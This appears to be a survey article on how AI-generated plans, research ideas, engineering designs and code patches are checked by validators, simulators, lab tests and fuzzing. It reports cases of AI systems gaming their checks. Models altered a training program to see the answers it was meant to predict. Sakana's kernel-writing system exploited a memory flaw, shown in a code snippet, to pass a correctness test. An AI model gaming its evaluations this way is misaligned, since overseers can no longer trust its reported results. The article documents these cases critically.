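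Travel planning falls between Blocksworld and plans with no written rules, because a program can check only some of what makes a trip work. In the benchmark TravelPlanner, an agent searches stored lists of flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. *ATLAS* (2025) explains that some constraints come from the traveller's request, such as a budget or a type of food, and others from common sense, such as keeping each day's activities in the same city.

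An itinerary passes only if it meets all 13 constraints. *TREK* (2026) reports that an early agent using GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the time. On requests with at least five constraints, *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports a pass rate of 36.8% for a system that divides the work among several agents and 2.1% for ReAct, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting.

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) describes a system that converts the benchmark's tests into critics and lets the model revise its itinerary up to ten times. The model revises in response to the tests, so they are no longer held out. This does no harm for a budget, because staying within it is the whole requirement. But a high score is then weak evidence that the itinerary meets needs nobody listed, such as enough time to change planes.

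The validator's facts may also be wrong. When *ATLAS* replaced TravelPlanner's stored lists with live Google searches, it had to change some constraints that turned out to be unrealistic. An itinerary could pass every test on the stored data and still depend on a flight that doesn't exist.

Even a simple rule can be ambiguous. La Malfa and colleagues found that the answer key of another trip-planning benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both cities, so three days in Paris and three in Rome take five days. GPT-5 lost marks because it counted the travel day only for the city of departure, which makes the trip six days long. This may help explain why GPT-5.4 scored 5% on these problems while Gemini 3 Flash scored 98%.

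### Plans that break no precondition and still fail

Feedback from a validator can lead a model to change a plan so that it no longer does what the user wanted. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a request for two trucks to drive to their destinations in parallel. When the validator reported a possible collision, the language model sometimes sent the trucks one after the other. The new plan was safe and passed every check, but the checks did not cover the user's request that the trucks drive in parallel.

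*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests plans for hidden faults in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. The simulator checks preconditions, such as having a free hand before picking something up. It also tracks hazards that don't stop the plan, such as bacteria spreading from raw meat. In one plan, GPT-5.4 handled raw bacon, touched the bread with unwashed hands and left the stove on. A validator that checked only whether each step was possible would have missed both hazards. Of GPT-5.4's 100 plans, 56 contained at least one hidden fault.

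The study then compared several ways of helping GPT-5.4:

| How GPT-5.4 planned | Broken preconditions per plan | Hidden faults per plan | Faultless plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| ReAct, with feedback from the simulator after each step | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Reviewing the finished plan against a checklist | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Predicting effects and hazards before each step | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

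Feedback on preconditions almost eliminated the faults it covered, but hidden faults, which it did not reveal, rose by more than three-quarters. The extra actions that GPT-5.4 took to fix other problems created new chances for contamination. The agent with feedback satisfied nearly every precondition but produced slightly fewer faultless plans than the one without it, which supports the objection to validators.

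Both kinds of self-review reduced hidden faults, though the checklist covered food and appliance safety problems, which are exactly what the simulator tracks. Self-review also requires a capable model. Llama 3.3 70B made slightly more errors after reviewing its plans than before.

The most successful method asked GPT-5.4 to keep track of the state and look for hazards, and the researchers also tested each instruction alone. Keeping track of the state cut broken preconditions from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left hidden faults unchanged. Looking for hazards halved the hidden faults but did little for preconditions. If a validator already checks preconditions, a model reviewer is therefore more useful when told to look for hazards that the validator doesn't cover.

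## Research proposals scored before and after they were carried out

A research proposal is also a plan, but no validator can check in advance whether its method will work. Reviewers can guess from the text, or somebody can do the research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) collected both kinds of evidence on the same 43 proposals, 24 written by a language model and 19 by human researchers. Reviewers rated the model's ideas higher on paper, but that lead disappeared once people had carried the ideas out.

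### Where the proposals came from

The proposals came from an earlier experiment in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). All were for new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce social bias or improve answers to mathematics problems. The human proposals came from 49 researchers, who each had ten days to write one. Most thought of an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

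For the AI side, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for papers on each of seven topics and then generated 4,000 short ideas per topic. About 95% were near-duplicates, which left around 200 per topic. The model then ranked these in a five-round tournament. In each round it compared pairs of proposals with similar scores so far, and the one it judged better gained a point.

The ranker had picked the accepted submission from a pair 71.4% of the time when conference submissions were rewritten as proposals. But on the ideas in this experiment, it agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time.

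A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide who had written it. Reviewers still rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84. Si also picked a second set of AI ideas by hand from the same pool, and these scored slightly higher than the ranker's choices.

### Carrying out 43 of them

For the follow-up, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, Si and colleagues let each researcher choose a topic and then randomly assigned them a proposal on it. The researchers did not know who or what had written their proposal. They could adjust the experiments but not the method, and they had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a short paper. The work took 103 hours on average. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

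| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. Their overall score dropped by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas.

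On the effectiveness scale that reviewers used after the ideas were carried out, 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods in some tests, 5 means mixed results, and 3 means mostly no improvement. The typical AI idea and the typical human idea therefore both ended up between mostly no improvement and mixed results, but reviewers had expected more of the AI idea.

The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but this is much weaker evidence than the AI ideas' larger drop in scores. When each idea counts once, none of the final differences is statistically significant (for effectiveness, *p* = 0.27). Most become significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whether people or AI produce better ideas. The study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't settle whether they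 were worse than the human ideas.

### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea for reducing social bias would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that success was hard to predict.

Once there were results, almost every reviewer discussed them. An elaborate AI method for producing empathetic responses turned out to be little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also noticed problems they could have found in the proposals but had rarely looked for, such as unusual measures of success, comparisons with only the simplest alternatives, and high computing costs. One researcher carrying out an AI-generated idea discovered that a dataset it relied on did not exist.

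The early scores barely predicted which ideas would do well. For effectiveness, the correlation between scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For the overall score, it was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward (−0.32), but with only 24 ideas this could easily be chance. Reviewers' frequent disagreement also adds noise to both sets of scores, which pushes the correlations toward zero, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

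### Why the AI ideas fell further

Luck in the tournament's noisy ranking doesn't explain the drop, because it helps an idea get selected without raising the score that a human reviewer gives later. The ranker could have caused the drop only if it favoured the same misleading features that reviewers liked. That seems unlikely, since its agreement with reviewers was barely above chance, but the study can't rule it out because nobody carried out the low-ranked AI ideas. The study also doesn't specify whether the ranker or Si selected its AI ideas.

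Luck in the first round of reviews probably explains more. The AI ideas in the follow-up had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all 49 ideas in each AI set. The human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for their full set. If these differences were noise in the ratings, scoring the ideas again would lower the AI average by about 0.5 and raise the human average by about 0.3. That would account for up to 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' changes, leaving more than half unexplained.

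Reviewers also seem to have judged finished work more strictly. The human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness held steady, but their overall score still fell by 0.63 points. If stricter judging lowered every project's score equally, it would explain about a third of the AI ideas' overall drop, but not why they fell further than the human ones. It might have lowered the AI ideas' scores more if they had more weaknesses for an experiment to expose, but those weaknesses would still be real.

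The people carrying out the ideas are a less likely cause. They made an average of 3.1 changes to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human one, all to experimental details, and reviewers rated the two groups of projects as almost equally faithful to the proposals. The main exception was in six AI projects, where the researchers replaced the proposed human evaluation of the results with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these proposals had earned high marks for excitement partly because it planned to recruit native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticized its lack of human evaluation. But when Si and colleagues left out all six, the average drop among the remaining AI ideas was slightly larger.

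The researchers spent less time on AI ideas (94 hours) than on human ones (113 hours). The shorter time may have weakened the results, or they may have finished sooner because the method was not working.

The findings have a limited scope because the ideas were all about prompting and the model that wrote them dates from 2024. The later scores take measured results into account, but they are still human judgments. Only one person carried out each idea, so a low score may partly reflect that person's choices.

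### Predicting results from a description

A model trained on past results might be able to predict which proposals will work, even if reviewers can't. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked experts and models which method had done better. On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers, and it was right 64.4% of the time on the same 45 pairs. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time, but without the extra training it was close to chance.

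Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons from the 43-proposal study, each between a new idea and an existing method. It got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is only weak evidence that the system can judge unpublished ideas.

Training on past results matters more here than model size. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. It picked the better method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which did not have this training.

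Another approach is to ask whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,099 proposals from conference submissions, leaving out the results, and labelled them using the original reviewers' soundness scores. Under a standard prompt, twelve models wrongly accepted an average of 74.0% of the unsound proposals. A stricter prompt, which told the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong, cut this rate to 19.9%, but it also cut the share of sound proposals they accepted from 91.8% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the stricter prompt.

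The original reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have marked some proposals down for faults that only the results revealed. But when Ho and colleagues used labels from experts who had seen only the proposals, the models still accepted 64.8% of the unsound ones.

Reading more of the literature may not do much to improve a model's forecasts of how its proposed experiments will turn out. In *rTaste* (2026), six frontier models proposed small experiments and forecast the results, and a separate agent then attempted all the experiments. Models that did their own reading and searching did not forecast measurably better than the same models given only the original paper and the experimental plans. The evidence is limited because each condition ran only once and the three judges of the experiments' soundness and value were all models, two of which were also being tested.

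An unreliable forecast can still save time if an experiment follows it. Most research agents decide which ideas to keep by running every candidate, according to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that first predicts which solution will do better and then checks by running it. It settled on its solutions six times faster than agents that relied on running everything, and its results were 6% better.

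### Proposals from newer models

More recent studies have compared newer models' ideas with human ones without carrying them out. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for new ideas based on the earlier work behind thousands of published papers. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas tried to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. Such an idea can be good, but a reviewer who sees one proposal at a time would not notice how often a model repeats this approach.

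Model judges may not notice when a research idea lacks novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed.

In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success. By contrast, reviewers in the 2024 experiment expected the AI ideas to be at least as effective as the human ones.

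This doesn't mean that models have become worse at research, because the human side now consisted of work that researchers had chosen to pursue and finish, instead of ideas they had written within ten days. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored slightly higher than the papers on soundness and well above them on presentation, but 9 points lower on expected success.

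### Using experiments to choose the ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored research ideas by experiment instead of by reviewers. A language model proposed ways to improve a program that trains AI models. The system had a model write the code for each idea, ran the code and returned the score. One task was to improve a small model's accuracy at mathematics, and the other was to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

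The main method was evolutionary search. The model first proposed a batch of 50 or 80 ideas. In the next round, half the new ideas varied or combined those that had beaten the starting program, and half were meant to be completely different. Later rounds devoted a growing share of ideas to building on earlier successes.

| Task | Starting program | Best result from the search | Best human result |
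|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

On the training-time task, the search also clearly beat best-of-n selection with the same number of ideas. The best human score in mathematics came from a student in a Stanford course. The search's 69.4% was slightly higher, but it was measured on the same problems used to pick the winner from hundreds of ideas, so it probably includes some luck and the lead means little. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas also work on larger models or other data.

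Carrying out an idea doesn't prevent cheating. During early development, models several times changed the training program so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers then fixed the evaluation settings and made the final check reveal one word at a time.

They also used reinforcement learning with the experimental scores to train an open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. The average score on the mathematics task rose from 0.253 to 0.343, with failed runs counted as zero, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. On the training-time task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 by the end.

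Suppose an ambitious idea has a one-in-ten chance of running and would then score 0.7, while a simple one almost always scores 0.5. The ambitious idea averages 0.07, so reinforcement learning steers the model toward the simple one. Evolutionary search can use the ambitious idea even if it works only once, because it keeps successes and builds on them. The training records fit this account. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, and the model learned to reason less.

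The comparison is uneven because the search used Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5, which are stronger than Qwen3-30B. Even in the search, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas with more rounds, while the other two models soon stopped improving.

Scoring failed runs as zero also penalizes ideas for the coding model's mistakes. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mathematics ideas, 84% ran successfully when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote the code.

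## Engineering designs judged by appearance, by simulation and by physical test

Testing a research idea about software may take only computing time, but testing a new machine part or medicine means making it first. Engineers therefore start with cheaper checks, such as inspecting or measuring a drawing and simulating the design, and build only what passes.

### Matching the shape

Computer-aided design (CAD) software stores an object as exact surfaces and dimensions. A language model can create a CAD design by writing a program that constructs it. Many benchmarks then compare the result with a reference shape.

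*Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) uses two common measures of how closely two shapes match. Volume overlap is the volume both shapes fill divided by the volume at least one of them fills, so a perfect match scores 1. Chamfer distance uses 30,000 points on each shape's surface and measures how far each is from the nearest point on the other shape, so a perfect match scores 0.

Neither measure shows whether parts fit together. Suppose a plate 100 mm square needs a 20.4 mm square hole for a 20 mm peg, and a model makes the hole 19.8 mm wide. The peg won't go in, but the volume overlap is

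(100² − 20.4²) / (100² − 19.8²) = 0.997.

*Text2CAD-Bench* scales every object to the same size before it computes the Chamfer distance, so a part ten times too large could get a perfect score. For its most realistic tasks, it also has a vision model score pictures of the design from eight angles, but such pictures are unlikely to show that a hole is 0.6 mm too narrow.

### Measuring the parts

*MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for catching such faults, with 106 designs for objects such as chairs, tables and card holders. The model receives a description of the object and a list of its parts, which specifies how they connect and how much clearance each joint needs. Software then checks the model's design for gaps in surfaces, parts that occupy the same space, and missing or wrong joints. Finally, a vision model judges from engineering drawings whether the design would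 serve its purpose and seems stable.

| Model | Program runs | Valid geometry | Looks functional | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 90% | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 66% | 52% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 58% | 43% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 57% | 47% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% | 2% | 2% |

The vision model rated 92 of GPT-6 Astra's 106 designs functional and 90 stable, so at least 76 must have received both ratings. Only 61 passed every check, so at least 15 of the designs rated both functional and stable had a fault that the software could measure.

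Some of these faults are hard to see from outside. Claude Opus 4.7 produced properly closed solids in 81 designs, but at least 17 of those could not be built because two parts occupied the same space. GPT-5.5 usually got the number of holes right and their diameter about right, but made some too shallow. It was second best at choosing the right type of joint but had the largest average error in clearance, 0.475 mm. In the plate example, an error that large could use up the whole clearance and jam the peg.

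Ratings from the best of three vision models had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings across 20 designs. But the human raters also judged rendered images, so this shows only that the model rates images much as people do.

*Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (2026) describes small programs that test whether a design meets the user's request, such as whether the points of a star are evenly spaced. They don't penalize a design for differing from the reference in ways that the request left open. On 125 designs, their results matched the majority view of five experts more closely than any other measure tested. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, and they were judging whether a design matched the request, not whether anyone could make it.

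Parts with correct measurements may still be impossible to assemble. Dong and colleagues did not check whether there was an order in which the parts could be put together. A shelf, for example, may fit in its final position but have no path into the cabinet.

### Running the design

Geometry also can't show whether a bracket will bend or a circuit will amplify a signal. A simulator estimates this by applying equations of physics to the design.

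*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EngDesign, a benchmark that uses simulators and other test programs to grade 101 design tasks from nine fields. In one kind of task, a model designs a controller to keep a stirred tank at the right temperature, and the grader simulates how the tank responds. An answer key would be of little use because infinitely many controllers meet the requirements. Every task comes with a reference design that passes, which shows that the task is possible.

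OpenAI's o3 did best of the twelve model versions tested, passing 34.4% of the time over three attempts at each task. GPT-4o passed 15.7% of the time.

| Field | Tasks | o3's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 10 | 63% |
| Signal processing | 18 | 41% |
| Computer architecture | 5 | 40% |
| Control systems | 18 | 35% |
| Structures | 13 | 31% |
| Operating systems | 8 | 25% |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 24% |
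| Digital hardware | 17 | 21% |
| Analog circuits | 5 | 0% |

None of the twelve models passed any analog circuit task. These models are several generations old, so their pass rates are weak evidence of what current models can do.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a third of the errors were violations of limits stated in the task, and nearly another third came from a lack of engineering knowledge. At most 7% were calculation errors, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have missed most of the problems.

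In a separate experiment with 71 of the tasks, Guo and colleagues gave four models the grader's results and let them revise their designs. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of these tasks, though the analog circuits still failed. With this feedback, the models could tune their designs to the grader, and a controller tuned to one simulated tank may do badly on a real tank that heats more slowly.

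### Faults in the simulator

A simulator is itself a program and can be wrong. A simple simulation of heat in a metal bar divides the bar into points and updates each temperature with the rule

new = old + *r* × (left + right − 2 × old).

The number *r* depends on the material, the spacing of the points and the length of the time step. Suppose the middle of the bar is at 80°C and the points on either side are at 20°C.

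| Version | Calculation | New temperature in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with *r* = 0.25 | 80 + 0.25 × (−120) | 50°C |
| Plus sign changed to minus | 80 − 0.25 × (−120) | 110°C |
| Correct rule, but the time step is too long (*r* = 0.75) | 80 + 0.75 × (−120) | −10°C |

With the wrong sign, the hot spot gets hotter. With the long time step, it becomes colder than anything around it, even though the rule is right. All three versions run without an error message. A simulator can also be accurate about everything it covers but leave out something important, such as wear or vibration.

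A search that optimizes a design against a simulator may exploit the simulator's faults. In the late 1990s, Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to develop software that controls the braking cable for aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Some evolved programs earned perfect scores by braking so violently that the force was too large for the simulator to store, and the number rolled over to zero. In reality, that force would have destroyed the aircraft. Lehman, Clune and colleagues retell the case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

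A design can pass a test on real hardware and still fail in use if the software that scores it has a flaw. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana reported that many kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel, listed as 150 times faster, was about three times slower when it worked properly.

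The benchmark was supposed to reject any kernel that gave wrong answers. But it computed the right answer first, and a kernel could then receive the same piece of memory for its own output. This simplified code shows how that can happen:

```python
expected = reference(x).cpu()       # copy the right answer, free the GPU memory
result = torch.empty_like(x)        # may reuse that memory without clearing it
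kernel(x, result)                   # may leave most of result untouched
passed = torch.allclose(result.cpu(), expected)
```

If the kernel writes nothing, `result` may still contain the right answer from the first line. The kernel then passes and seems extremely fast because it has skipped the work. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw to avoid the correctness check in some cases and had found other loopholes. The company then tightened the benchmark. Filling the output memory with meaningless numbers before each run would have exposed this trick.

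### Models as judges of simulations

An engineer could have a language model review a simulator before trusting its results if the model could recognize a broken simulation. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with 32 short Python programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids. They made a broken copy of each by changing a sign, adding a false term or disabling a step, and every broken copy still ran. They also made versions with misleading comments or meaningless names, for a total of 256 programs.

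Two Gemini models first judged each program by reading it. They could then take up to six actions, such as changing and running the program or analysing its output, before giving a final verdict. Gemini 3.7 Flash, at its higher thinking setting, was right 93% of the time from reading alone, and running the programs added only 1.9 percentage points. With its thinking switched off, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.3 points from running them. But when the comments were misleading, that version accepted only 25% of the sound programs even after running them.

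Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes correctly rejected a broken program without identifying the fault. With thinking switched on, its explanation missed every real defect in 31% of correct rejections. In one case with thinking switched off, a fluid simulation had a reversed sign and its output was no longer numeric. The model flagged the bad output but attributed it to a calculation that was correct. An engineer who followed this advice would have changed working code and left the fault in place.

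Gemini 3.7 Flash identified at least one real defect in every broken program it rejected. Another Gemini model graded these explanations. A human expert rechecked 20 of them and agreed with the grader on at least 18 for each measure.

Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted a wave simulation that contained a false force, which broke a conservation law. It had run a numerical test, and the results matched the values it expected, but the test didn't target that force. Checking whether the wave was gaining energy without a source might have caught the error.

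In another experiment, eight smaller open models had to say whether a program, its equations, a written description and a table of results all described the same system. The models reported a conflict in 47% of the cases where all four agreed and in 63% of those where the program was broken, so their warnings were weak evidence of a fault.

These results come from textbook programs averaging 58 lines. Researchers planted faults in them, which often made the output grow without limit. Professional engineering simulators are far larger, and their errors may produce believable numbers.

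### Proteins in the laboratory

Protein design offers a direct comparison between computed scores and physical tests. Many medicines work by binding to a particular protein in the body, called the target. To design a small protein that binds to a target, a designer usually goes through these steps:

1. Propose a three-dimensional shape that fits against the target.
2. Choose a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into that shape.
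3. Use a prediction model to estimate how the sequence will fold and sit against the target.
4. Send the designs with the best predicted scores to a laboratory.

The laboratory then makes each protein and tests whether it binds. The computed score can't establish this because it is only a prediction, based largely on proteins whose structures are already known. The real protein may fold differently than predicted, clump together or be impossible to produce. Picking the best scores from a large pool also favours designs that the prediction model scores too highly.

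In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding across five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, and specialized models supplied the sequences and selected the candidates, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs and detected binding in 35 (10.9%).

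All 322 designs had passed the computer screening, so 89% of the accepted designs failed the laboratory test. The screening's false-accept rate is unknown, because measuring it would require testing some of the rejected designs.

A hit rate of 11% can be useful, because a developer may need only one good binder and lab tests can identify it. But the rate depends heavily on the target. The Japanese news site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 binders for the easiest target and one for the hardest. If OpenAI divided the designs evenly, with about 64 per target, the hit rates were about 28% and 1.6%. A developer would then need to test about 10 designs for the easiest target and about 190 for the hardest to have a 95% chance of finding at least one binder.

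Starting from a protein that already binds is much easier. When OpenAI's models redesigned the binding loops of six existing antibody fragments, 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound.

A model that leads on computer-graded tests may not lead in the laboratory. On a benchmark that grades designs by computer, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7% and the specialized tool RFdiffusion scored 27.8%. But 凤凰网 points out that GPT-6.2's laboratory hit rate of 10.9% was below the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper. These comparisons involve different OpenAI models, and the laboratory figures come from separate campaigns, so they don't show that RFdiffusion is better. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, which covers an earlier project, warned that computed evaluations of protein models often have limited value because better scores may not mean more useful proteins.

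Anthropic had reported a similar campaign in August 2026. Claude chose and ran existing protein-design tools, and two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, according to *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026). Claude found at least one binder for 14 of 15 targets. A sixteenth target clumped and gave no usable measurement, so a physical test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the design.

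Binding is only an early step towards a medicine. As oaoage notes, developers still have to test whether the protein binds only to its target, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe.

### Costs, delays and missing evidence

| Check | Typical cost and delay | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at or measuring a CAD design | Seconds to minutes of computing | The part breaks, bends or can't be assembled |
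| Simulating it | Seconds for a simple model, up to days for a detailed one, and sometimes a software licence | The simulator is wrong or leaves something out |
| Making and testing it | Often weeks, plus materials and laboratory work | The test conditions differ from those in use |

The cost of a licence can limit who can repeat a check. A third of the EngDesign tasks need commercial or specialized software such as MATLAB or Cadence.

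Horsman (2026) reports in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Anthropic's protein design run covering many targets used 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests cost at least another $100,000. If that covers all 1,320 designs, testing cost at least $76 per design and $282 per successful binder. At these prices, computer screening is worthwhile even if most of the designs it accepts fail, provided it discards enough bad designs and keeps enough good ones.

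Small proteins are unusually easy to test because a laboratory can make hundreds and measure them all the same way. Few engineering teams could afford to build hundreds of engines or bridges to find the 11% that work.

There is much less evidence about physical products outside biology. Nobody has manufactured the reference designs in *MUSE* or the models' versions, and EngDesign doesn't test designs beyond simulation. Neither benchmark can show how often a mechanical part or a circuit that passes its checks would fail once built. Measuring this would require building a random sample of the accepted designs, along with some of the rejected ones to see how many good designs were wrongly rejected.

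## Critics and test generators that search for faults

Looking for faults in a program or an argument takes much less work than building a bridge to see whether it fails. A computer can search for faults by running a program on thousands of inputs. A person or a language model can also read the work, claim that a particular part is wrong and give a reason.

### Trying thousands of inputs

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. The tester doesn't need to know the right answers, but a program that returns a wrong answer without crashing will pass the test. Property-based testing catches some of those programs. The tester writes a rule that every correct output must obey, and the computer generates inputs and searches for one whose output breaks the rule.

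In Gozel's experiment, the winning program wrongly merged (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). Merging intervals correctly can never increase their total length, so a short test can look for violations of that rule:

```python
import random

for _ in range(1000):
    starts = [random.randint(0, 20) for _ in range(3)]
    intervals = [(s, s + random.randint(1, 5)) for s in starts]
    before = sum(end - start for start, end in intervals)
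    after = sum(end - start for start, end in merge_intervals(intervals))
    assert after <= before, intervals
```

For (1, 2) and (3, 4), the total length is 2 before merging and 3 afterwards. When the test reaches a case like this, the last line stops the program and prints the intervals. The tester doesn't have to think of the case in advance or supply the right answer. But a function that always returned an empty list would pass this test, so testers usually combine several properties.

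EvalPlus, which Liu and colleagues built in 2023 to test HumanEval solutions, combines fuzzing with differential testing, which compares two programs' results on the same input. It started with about 30 inputs per exercise and altered them for up to an hour, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Some altered inputs, such as a negative length, make no sense for the exercise, so the researchers wrote conditions for 83 of the 164 exercises to filter them out.

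GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two openly available models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests now beat it. Most of the new tests were redundant, since a selection averaging 16 per exercise gave almost the same scores as all 764. The most useful way to choose tests was to keep those that other models' incorrect programs had failed.

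Differential testing is only as good as the reference solution, and 18 of HumanEval's 164 were faulty. One of them, which was supposed to check whether a date is valid, contained these lines:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

One reference solution rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December, because Python gives `and` precedence over `or`. The original tests missed this error. A correct program would have failed a comparison with this solution, so Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before comparing programs with them.

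### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for faults in patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. A language model first wrote extra tests for each issue, including tests for any lines related to the human fix that no test had yet run. The model then wrote plausible but wrong versions of the human fix that passed the original tests, and added tests to reject any that also passed the extra tests.

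Covering more lines helped only slightly, raising the number of tasks on which the new tests rejected at least one patch from 190 to 198 out of 500. The deliberately wrong versions raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result, so coverage alone is a poor guide to how many faults a test suite will catch.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

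One issue was a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. Without this conversion, 25 patches passed the original test, which used the password "secret", but failed the new test, which used a password that was not text. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so a maintainer could reasonably argue that the new test is too strict.

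In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests were more clearly too strict because they required details specific to the human fix. The researchers corrected these tests by hand before counting. Leaving out those tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%. But anyone who uses this method without checking the tests in the same way will reject some good patches.

*SWE-ABS* needs a human fix to start from, which a reviewer of a new patch doesn't have. The reviewer can still look where faults are likely, such as in extra changes to the program's behaviour. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), 36.4% of the certainly wrong patches had faults there.

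### A critic trained on inserted bugs

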